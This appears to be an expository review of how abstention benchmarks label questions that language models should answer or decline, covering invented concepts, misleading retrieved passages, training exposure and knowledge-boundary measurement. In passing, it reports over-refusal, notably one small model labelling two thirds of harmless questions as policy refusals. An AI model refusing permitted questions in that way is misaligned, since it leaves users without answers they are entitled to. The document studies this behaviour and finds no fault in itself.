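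The Arctic science test from the first section, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, covers newer models and uses 194 questions from research papers. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, three Claude models abstained 36.1–48.5% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 abstained significantly more when the right answer was removed, by about 11 percentage points each.

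The benchmark labels every abstention as false if the right answer is present, because the source paper answers the question. But the models didn't have the paper. Astra also had the best overall score, 54.1%, which counts correct answers when one was available and abstentions when none was. Together, these figures imply that when the right answer was present and Astra gave an answer, it was correct about nine times out of ten. Given that accuracy, Astra may have abstained on the other questions because it didn't know the answers rather than because it was too cautious, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

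Whether a question is answerable can depend on the model. For FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Kirichenko and colleagues treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the most recent knowledge cut-off among the models. Suppose an answer changed in March 2023, after one model's training data ended but before another's did. The question would count as answerable for both, although the first model could give only the outdated answer.

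### Invented concepts

An evaluator can also invent concepts that a model should know nothing about. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They also invented named things such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They then searched for each concept in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared there. They count a model as hallucinating if it gives information about one of the remaining concepts.

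Jung and Gonen asked six small open models about every concept in several ways. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. So in at least 17% of cases, a model explained a concept but didn't confirm that it existed when asked directly. The question "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

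Tests on a smaller sample included more models. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed to abstain.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Named things: does it exist? | Named things: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
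| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 |

The two Gemini models, both from 2026, show the gap clearly. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted about one in 16 invented terms as real but explained about two in five. Reasoning had a less consistent effect than in *AbstentionBench*. The reasoning models generally hallucinated more, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

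Some of the gap may come from the invented terms themselves, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so someone who had never seen the phrase could work out what it would mean. The benchmark counts that explanation as a hallucination if the model presents it as the meaning of an established term. This scoring is easier to defend for an invented strike or train crash, because a model couldn't work out what happened from the name alone.

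Finding no matches is also imperfect evidence that something doesn't exist, because Dolma ends in 2023 and an exact search misses other spellings. In further checks on part of the benchmark, a web search flagged 4.6% of the concepts as existing, and 6.9% had variants that appeared in the corpus. Removing either group didn't change the findings.

This benchmark counts a flat denial that the concept exists as correct, while *DeclineCraft*, discussed in the first section, counts it as a failure. Both rules are defensible, since the first protects users from invented facts and the second also requires the model to have grounds for a denial. But a model that responds "There is no such thing" to every unfamiliar name will do well on this benchmark and badly on *DeclineCraft*.

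Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and at 0.31 with those on common concepts. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when testing how models handle unfamiliar material. The result is also a problem for labels based on whether a concept exists. Such labels require a model to answer questions about a rare disease and abstain on questions about an invented one, but a model that learned almost nothing about the rare disease in training may have no way to tell them apart.

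Because every invented concept calls for abstention, a program that never answered anything would score perfectly. Jung and Gonen therefore tested the models on common real concepts too. Three of the models that most often abstained correctly on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen then read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 17.2% still made false claims about related subjects.

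### The same labels for nine models

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines questions that call for an answer with questions that call for abstention, and fixes all the labels in advance. Of its 1,200 questions, 960 come from public datasets about general knowledge, common sense, science and medicine. The other 240 are synthetic. Some are about invented people or records, some are about invented links between plausible things, and some leave out information needed to choose an answer. In one question of the last kind, somebody moves one of two identical folders, and the system is asked which one was moved.

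Each model had to label its response as an answer, an abstention for lack of knowledge, or a refusal for policy reasons. Meng and colleagues counted unreadable output separately. The main score is the share of all questions on which the model answered correctly when it should answer or abstained when it should abstain. The table gives percentages for five of the nine models on the 1,080 test questions.

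| Model | Main score | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Policy refusals, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.0 | 48.3 | 92.5 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 54.0 | 44.2 | 93.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 34.3 | 100 | 36.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5 | 41.4 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.7 | 8.2 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 67.1 |

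The separate categories matter most for the last model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which labelled two thirds of its replies as policy refusals although the questions were harmless. An evaluator who counted every non-answer as abstention would have mistaken these refusals for extreme caution by the model about its own knowledge. The model scored below the 19.7% that a program would get by always abstaining.

A fixed label doesn't reflect whether the model being tested can answer the question. Qwen3-8B abstained on 312 of the 867 answerable test questions, and the benchmark counts all 312 abstentions as unnecessary. But the model was right on only 53.5% of the 555 it did answer. If it would have done no better on the other 312, at least 145 of its abstentions avoided a wrong answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the benchmark records 16 missed abstentions, all on synthetic questions, but the model also gave 399 wrong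 answers to questions labelled as answerable. If the reference were what the model was able to answer, abstaining would have been correct for those 399 too, and the number of missed abstentions would rise from 16 to 415.

Every problem in a mathematics competition has an answer, so a benchmark that labels questions by answerability would count every abstention as over-abstention. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models with a partial reward for abstaining, without labels showing which problems were too hard. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a version trained only to succeed. The share of correct answers fell by just 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the added abstentions replaced wrong answers. The training relied on each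 model's own successes and failures, which an evaluator can learn only by testing that model.

Models may also identify the unanswerable questions by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on patterns of letters and words. Given one unanswerable and one answerable question from the test set, it ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were more typical of the synthetic questions. The researchers call this a warning about what the test measures. Qwen3-8B abstained on all 213 unanswerable test questions, but it may have detected that it lacked the information or responded to cues in the wording.

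The prompt also had a large effect. Shorter instructions raised Llama-3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 11.3% to 72.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41.4% to 37.5%. The model's knowledge and the labels were the same under both prompts.

### Whether the documents contain the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, which can serve as another outside reference. If an employee asks about the notice period in a contract, the model should answer when the passages state it and abstain when they don't, whatever the model remembers about contracts in general. Joren and colleagues made this idea precise in *Sufficient Context* (2025). According to Setiawan's summary in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), they found that strong models often hallucinate instead of abstaining when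 the context is insufficient.

An evaluator can check sufficiency without testing the model, and can change the label by changing the passages. Setiawan's experiment did this with 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, where an answer usually needs facts from two passages. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- In the supportive version, all the passages came from the question's known sources.
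- In the degraded version, two of the five were replaced with related passages that lacked the answer.
- In the missing version, none of the passages contained the answer.
- In the misleading version, one passage gave a wrong answer and the other four gave none.

To make the misleading passages, a program replaced the right answer with another of the same type. In a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, for example, it changed only her name, to Anne Archer. This worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The model was supposed to answer in the first two versions and abstain in the last two.

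Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered about 79% of the time in the supportive and degraded versions and at most 3% of the time in the missing version, so they could recognise missing evidence well when told to look for it. In the misleading version, they answered 41.6% of the time on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. The planted name appeared in 63% of those answers, and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient reduced the average only to 37.8%.

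Setiawan concludes that the instruction makes a model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is true. That is a fair account of the result, but it raises a doubt about the label. The instructions told the models to use only the passages, and the altered passage contained an answer. The benchmark requires a model to decline the question, even though the model should answer "Anne Archer" if the test is sufficiency and "Tami Lynn" if the test is truth.

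To abstain for a good reason, the model would have to detect that something was wrong. It could compare the altered passage with its own memory, but without any passages the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually couldn't recall the right answer. A wrong answer from memory could still conflict with the passage. The other four passages didn't contradict the altered one. The remaining clue was awkwardness in the altered text. An audit found that 13% of the replacements were visibly broken, and the models abstained more on HotpotQA, perhaps because changing one name can break the link between two passages.

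In one tested remedy, the model answers once with the passages and once from memory, and abstains if it is confident in its memory and the two answers conflict. This reduced the answer rate in the misleading version to 13.3%, but caused many unnecessary abstentions when the passages were sound. The remedy works only as well as the model's memory, so it brings back the question of what the model knows, which a reference based on documents was supposed to avoid.

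Whether a passage is sufficient can also be unclear. For example, if it gives someone's years of birth and death, a reader has to subtract one from the other to get an approximate age. In Setiawan's audit of 200 degraded contexts, a single person judged 96% to be sufficient or borderline and 4% insufficient. People may disagree about only a few cases when documents are this short, but disagreement is likely to be more common with long reports, where the answer depends on combining several passages.

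### When a right answer counts as a failure

Under the misleading condition, a model that gave the right answer despite the false passage still failed. This happened in about 100 (4.3%) of the 2,350 answers that the three models gave across all five instructions and checks. Setiawan defends this scoring by saying that the benchmark tests "detection of unreliable context, not chance override". The paper reports these answers separately.

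The defence is reasonable for some uses. A law firm may need to trace every statement to a document in the file. A correct answer that contradicts the file is then of little use, because nobody can check where it came from, but a warning about the conflict would be valuable. Someone who only wants to know who sang a song would be better off with the right name. The defence also implies that, if the test measures how closely a model follows the evidence supplied, the model that repeated the planted name did best. The label makes sense only if the test measures whether a model detects unreliable evidence, and a correct answer from memory may be a sign that it did.

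*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) uses a more extreme version, with no documents at all. It took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and labelled all of them "should abstain", so a model's accuracy equals its abstention rate. Without special instructions, GPT-4o answered every question and received a hallucination rate of 100%. Any answer that correctly rejected a popular myth counted as a hallucination. Only replies that began with the word "abstain" counted as abstentions, so even "I don't know" would have failed.

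Hintsanen states that the test measures whether abstention is enforced, not factual accuracy. It is legitimate to measure this in a system that must never answer without documents. When told to abstain if evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o did so on all 100 questions and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. These figures show how well each model followed an instruction. The 100% figure without the instruction is harder to defend, because the model hadn't been told that its own knowledge didn't count as evidence. A program that replied "abstain" to everything would also have scored perfectly. Hintsanen's main experiment partly guards against this by including 10 answerable questions among its 50.

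### What the model met in training

When a model answers without documents, its evidence is its training data. An evaluator might therefore expect it to answer questions about facts in those data and abstain on the rest. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) built a test on this basis in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, using 3,000 "seen" questions and 3,000 "unseen" ones.

The seen questions come from three datasets based on versions of Wikipedia from 2018 or earlier. All 26 models had later knowledge cut-offs, and developers often train on Wikipedia, so the researchers inferred that the facts were in the models' training data. The unseen questions come from 20 templates. Some are about future events, and others are about people with randomly generated names. The researchers had checked online for any such people. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones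 for seen questions, and the share of replies that give no information for unseen questions.

A model's score on the seen questions did not predict its score on the unseen ones. The correlation between the two scores was 0.27 with no worked examples and 0.34 with four, and neither was statistically significant. It rose to 0.62 when two additional examples showed the model saying it was unsure. GPT-3.5-turbo did best on the seen questions and a small Gemma model did best on the unseen ones, where larger models tended to do worse. A test with only one kind of question would therefore have given a misleading ranking.

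The unseen label can go out of date. One unseen template asks who won bronze medals at the Paris Olympics, which hadn't happened when Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions in April 2024. A model trained since then may know the answers, but the scoring allows no correct answer to an unseen question, so the 150 questions from that template now need a new label. The seen label doesn't go out of date this way, but it shows only that a model probably had a chance to learn the fact.

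A model may not learn everything in its training data, even when the developer repeats the material. HTX and Mistral AI's *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a model adapted for Singapore's public sector. The developers repeated sources such as Singapore's legislation up to four times in one stage of training, and later trained the model on questions and answers generated from official documents. On a test built from statutes, it scored 86.4%, compared with 48.8–61.4% for five other models, but still got about one question in seven wrong. Some of the questions require legal reasoning, so not every error means that the model failed to learn a fact. But an evaluator who labelled every question "should answer" because the statutes were in the training data would include questions that this model couldn't answer correctly.

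### Facts that appear only once

The best-known theoretical link between training data and hallucination is a theorem in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Put roughly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

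The reasoning starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next statement is about somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The model has no information about that person's birthday and no pattern from which to infer it. If it imitates its training text, which usually gives a date, it will produce one of 365 dates and almost certainly be wrong.

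The theorem makes several assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to all other questions, and there is only one way to write it. The training text has no errors, although it may include "I don't know" as a valid reply. Test questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%,

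hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It covers all replies to which the model gives a probability above 1 ÷ *E*, and is the difference between how often they occur in the training distribution and how often the model produces them.

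For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the lower limit is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. If *N* is one million, the third term is 0.118 and the limit is about 8%. The simple rule, which gives 20%, is therefore an approximation for very large collections.

The theorem allows a model to avoid hallucinating if its calibration term, δ, is large. A model that says "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but its δ is large because it no longer imitates text that usually gives answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text keeps δ small, and that later training should increase it. The theorem is therefore about models that haven't yet been trained to abstain. In its summary of the research, OpenAI likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

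The theorem's limit applies to every learning method, including one that perfectly memorises each fact the first time. Such a model would make errors only about facts it had never seen, so the theorem doesn't imply that models fail to learn facts they see only once. The share of facts seen once matters because it is an estimate of how many more are missing from the training data. An evaluator can use it to predict an overall error rate, but not to decide whether a model should answer a question about one particular birthday.

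A model can make many errors even when few facts appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues discuss references to books and articles, which tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other publications. The theorem would give a low minimum error rate for these references, yet models have often invented them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a lower limit on errors. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details compared with a database of titles. Repeated exposure is therefore a weak reason for labelling a question "should answer".

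Using exposure as a reference also requires access to the training data, which many developers keep secret. Zheng and colleagues had to infer what their models had seen. Meng and colleagues labelled questions by how likely they were to be in training data, but warn that the labels can't show whether a model trained on any particular question. Jung and Gonen had better evidence for OLMo-7B, because they searched Dolma, the collection it was trained on. But a search for exact wording can still miss a fact that the text states in other words.

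## How can questioning a language model show what it knows?

Training data can show only that a model had the chance to learn a fact. An evaluator can question the model to find out whether it did, but must first decide which answers would count as knowing. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) questioned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers can't all be true, so it is debatable whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals.

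Fierro and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether a model knows that platypuses are mammals, depending on which philosophical definition of knowledge they use. If knowing means having a true belief that agrees with everything else the believer accepts, the model doesn't know it, because its answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals. If knowing means having a true belief with a justification, the model does know it, because it could explain step by step which features platypuses share with other mammals. It also knows it if a belief only has to lead to correct predictions most of the time, since hardly any mammals lay eggs. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions, so the first definition may be too strict for anyone to meet.

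The researchers also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups favoured a definition on which knowledge comes from aiming at the truth and succeeding for that reason, but there is no agreed test for this in a language model.

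Some researchers set aside the dispute over whether models have beliefs and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that this predicts the choices of highly capable models well in one-off decision problems, but was less useful for early models. A sceptic could accept this result and still deny that the models believe anything. Others set stricter conditions for belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that a single verbal report isn't enough, and that beliefs must also meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) proposes a middle position called tacit knowledge, which requires a structure inside the model that causes the behaviour. Questions alone can't reveal such a structure.

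An evaluator of abstention can use a behavioural definition of knowledge, because the label only has to show whether the model could give the right answer, not whether it was justified in giving it.

### Every wording, some wording or none

A model may answer a question correctly when it is worded one way but not another. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines three kinds of fact. For each wording *q* of a question, let *P*(*q*) be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let ε be a threshold above 0.5.

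- Prompt-agnostic facts have *P*(*q*) > ε for every wording.
- Prompt-sensitive facts have *P*(*q*) > ε for some wordings but not for others.
- Unanswerable facts have *P*(*q*) < ε for every wording.

The knowledge boundary encloses the prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts, so one successful wording is enough to put a fact inside it.

Because nobody can try every wording of a question, the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three nested boundaries. The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right in all the wordings tested. The parametric boundary contains those it would get right in at least one possible wording, and the universal boundary contains everything that humans know and can express as a question and answer. Suppose a model answers two wordings of a question correctly and fails a third. The fact is inside the parametric boundary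 but outside the outward one. If the evaluator had tried only the two successful wordings, the fact would have been inside both. Testing more wordings can remove facts from the outward boundary but never add them, and it can reveal more facts inside the parametric boundary. No number of failures proves that a fact lies outside the parametric boundary, because the next wording might work.

A search for a wording that gets the correct answer also needs limits, because the wording it finds could hint at that answer. Yin and colleagues built a program that converts the words of an ordinary question into numbers. It adjusts the numbers to make the correct answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the question's original meaning, and turns them back into words when they come close to the numbers for real words. The table shows how often two older models gave the target answer.

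| Model and test | Real facts (ParaRel) | Real facts (KAssess) | False facts (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one wording | 34.4% | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, any of several wordings | 54.8% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, optimised wording | 71.4% | 69.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-2, one wording | 9.3% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-2, any of several wordings | 18.2% | 13.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, optimised wording | 47.7% | 24.7% | 2.8% |

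On ParaRel, the share of facts inside Llama 2's boundary rose from 34% to 71% without any change to the model. The false facts help check whether the optimised wordings were leaking answers. If so, the wordings should have worked for false answers too, but they rarely did. This check is imperfect because a model has often learned a true answer that competes with the false one, while a true answer it has not learned may have no competitor. But the optimised wordings also never succeeded on a separate set of made-up biological facts.

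Asking the model to judge statements as true or false worked much worse. Llama 2 accepted 44.2% of the ParaRel facts in at least one wording, but also 36.5% of the false statements.

The optimising program needs the correct answer in advance, so an ordinary user couldn't use it. If a model declines a plainly worded question and could have answered only a version no user would write, calling this over-abstention judges the model on a question it wasn't asked.

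### Encoded facts and known facts

A model can also get a fact wrong when asked directly but right in another context, as in the earlier treaty example. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how often something like this happens. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

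- Two questions test whether the fact is encoded. The model either continues the Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name, or reads the same passage with a question about the bassist at the end. One success is enough.
- Four questions test whether the fact is known. Two wordings ask who the bassist was, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the others. The model has to pass all four, without the passage.
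- Four multiple-choice versions test whether the model recognises the answer.

The researchers collected eight answers to each question from each of 13 models, with some randomness in the choice of words. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The researchers repeated the tests with thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They counted a fact as encoded only if the model could produce it without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. The two settings together produced about 4.5 million answers.

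The results sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
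| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 25–33% without thinking. Their table gives slightly higher figures for recall failure, 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. So most of these models' failures were on facts they could reproduce in the right context. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that weren't encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

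Among the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models had stored many more facts, including many they couldn't produce when asked.

Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly every model, but not in multiple-choice form, because the models could often recognize the correct answer even when they couldn't produce it unprompted.

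Calling a fact "encoded" slightly overstates what the test shows, because the passage before the missing answer is typically about 100 words long and a model might use clues in it to work out an answer it hadn't stored. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding answers that were easy to guess. They relied on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose the facts, write the questions and grade the answers. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample, so the grading was probably sound. But the 95–98% figure covers only facts that appear in Wikipedia, so it is little evidence of what the models retain from a company handbook or a local newspaper.

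### How the settings move the boundary

The figures for encoding and knowing differ partly because of the passage and partly because encoding requires one success while knowing requires four. GPT-5's results show the effect of requiring four. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, which implies that it passed both wordings in at least one direction for about 92%. So about 65% of the encoded facts count as known if the rule requires success in both directions, and about 92% if it requires success in at least one.

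If GPT-5 can name the bassist when given the band, but can't name the band when given the bassist and abstains, the "some" rule counts this as over-abstention and the "every" rule doesn't. Neither rule quite fits a test of abstention, because the model was deciding whether to answer one particular question. Its answers to that question when it isn't allowed to abstain are more direct evidence of its ability than its answers to the reverse question.

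Wording seems to matter less in WikiProfile than in the work of Yin and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more conversational versions, and found no significant differences in success rates. However, a model can have the same success rate with two wordings while failing on different facts in each. Yin and colleagues' earlier experiments also used much weaker models and counted a success if the model answered correctly under any wording, rather than comparing success rates between wordings.

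Thinking moves the boundary much further. GPT-5 knew 61.8% of the facts without thinking and 84.1% with it. When GPT-5 can recall a fact only by thinking, abstaining is warranted if thinking is off and unnecessary if it is on. An evaluator should therefore use the same thinking setting to label the questions and to test the abstentions.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking raised both the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct and the chance that nearly all were. More varied answers could explain the first increase but not the second. When the researchers prompted the Gemma models, which had no such training, to reason step by step, the models gave at least one correct answer to more questions but were correct less consistently. Thinking would therefore seem to help those models if one correct answer in eight counted as knowing a fact, but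 to hurt them if seven were required.

### How reliable is a label based on eight answers?

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly each time. With unlimited attempts, it would be right more often than wrong and would pass. With eight attempts it needs at least five correct answers, since four out of eight is not more than half. The chance of passing is

27.9% (five right) + 20.9% (six) + 9.0% (seven) + 1.7% (eight) ≈ 59%

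If the model has the same 59.4% chance of passing each of the four knowledge questions and the results are independent, it has about a 12% chance of passing all four (0.594⁴) and an 84% chance of passing at least one of the two encoding tests. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of success, again assuming the same chance on every question.

| Chance of a correct answer | Passes one test | Encoded (passes at least one of two) | Known (passes all four) |
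|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% | 79% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

At 60%, the fact would receive the label "encoded but not known" 73% of the time, even though the passage makes no difference in this example. Sampling error makes a "some" rule too generous and an "every" rule too strict, so using them together can create an apparent recall problem.

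It can't explain most of the WikiProfile result. When Calderon and colleagues required every gradable answer to an encoding question to be correct, frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly would meet that standard on one question less than 2% of the time, so the models must have been almost certain to answer correctly on most of the passages. Their lower success without the passage is therefore real, although the number of facts labelled "not known" is probably somewhat too high.

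The researchers justify using eight answers per question by showing that the share of facts passing each type of question would change by less than half a percentage point if they sampled again. This is good evidence that the totals are reliable, because random errors in 2,150 labels largely cancel out. It doesn't show that any single label is reliable, which an evaluator needs to decide whether a particular abstention was justified. With 100 answers per question, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly would pass one test 97% of the time and all four about 90% of the time. But profiling one frontier model with eight answers per question already costs about $500.

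### Programs that search for the boundary

WikiProfile tests facts chosen in advance. Two projects from 2026 instead have a program decide what to ask next. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) used a language model with 9 billion parameters to question three smaller ones. After each reply, their program calculates the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. The questioner is rewarded for changes in entropy between replies, because Wang and Lu expect the largest changes near the boundary of what a model knows. They classify a question as inside the boundary if the entropy is at most 40 and outside if it is at least 170. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell between these thresholds.

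Judging by their examples, this boundary seems better at separating short factual questions from open-ended ones than at separating known facts from unknown ones. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" is inside, with an entropy of 26.6, while "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" is outside, with 205.7. A model could write a sensible answer about telemedicine in many different ways, which raises the entropy even if it knows the subject well. Longer replies probably raise it too. The entropy of a choice among 100,000 words is at most about 17 bits, so values of 170 must be totals over many words, and these totals grow with length. The treaty question is also ambiguous, because several Russo-Persian wars ended with different treaties, so a confident reply may only mean that the model overlooked the ambiguity.

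Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, ask a model for everything it can say about a subject. Their program removes repeated statements and stops when a round of questioning produces few new ones, or after 15 rounds. They compared four ways of asking by testing the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on three areas of machine learning. The best method divided each subject into five parts and each part into five more, then questioned the model about all 25. This produced about 20 times as many distinct statements as asking "What else?". A model that appears to have run out of things to say may therefore produce more when asked a more specific question.

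The researchers then pooled the statements from three sizes of Llama 3.1 and calculated each model's share. The 8-billion-parameter version produced 27.3% of the pool, the 70-billion version 36.9% and the 405-billion version 39.0%. They interpret this as knowledge growing with size. But the shares add up to 103%, so at most about 3% of the pooled statements came from more than one model. The largest model is unlikely to lack nearly everything the smallest one stated. More likely, each model produced a different selection from a large stock of shared knowledge, or the program failed to recognise the same fact in different words. The researchers could find out by asking each model about the statements that only the others produced.

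Yang and colleagues call the result an "extractable knowledge frontier" that depends on the method of questioning. An evaluator of abstention can take a correct statement in the pool as evidence that the model could answer a question about it, but a statement's absence is very weak evidence that the model couldn't.

### What preset questions leave out

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object in *Beyond Questions* that preset questions reveal only what a test's designers thought to ask. A model may know much about a town's history but get no credit because every question is about the town's population. The same test can overrate a model that has learned little except the popular facts. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and the best models already score close to the maximum on many tests.

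Their alternative, BeQu, is to ask a model to list all the facts it knows about a subject, or to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. A second model checks the list against Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the facts extracted from the sources that the model's list covers. The researchers tested 20 models on 500 subjects in September and October 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 26.4% and a precision of 84.4%. GPT-5 Nano had a recall of only 8.9% but a precision of 92.8%.

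The models may have known more than their low recall suggests. The sources yielded about 110 facts per subject, including minor ones that a sensible summary would omit, and the prompt suggested as few as five to ten for obscure subjects. In a separate test, changing the suggested number raised GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.4%. The checker also agreed with human judgements only about 80% of the time.

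More thinking had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. The average list grew from 11 to 23 statements, recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. These averages imply that the sources supported roughly seven in ten of the additional statements. Many of the empty lists and short answers at low effort therefore left out things the model could have said correctly. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, effort made little difference overall.

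Open-ended requests reveal knowledge that a fixed test would miss, but they don't replace direct questions as a reference for abstention. A person asked to describe Martin Luther King might leave out his date of birth without having forgotten it, so an evaluator who wants to label an abstention on the date still has to ask for it directly.

### Lucky guesses, leaked questions and withheld answers

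Asking a question repeatedly exposes many lucky guesses. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 3% chance of answering correctly at least five times out of eight. With two options the chance is 36%, so a test that repeats a single true-or-false question needs a stricter rule.

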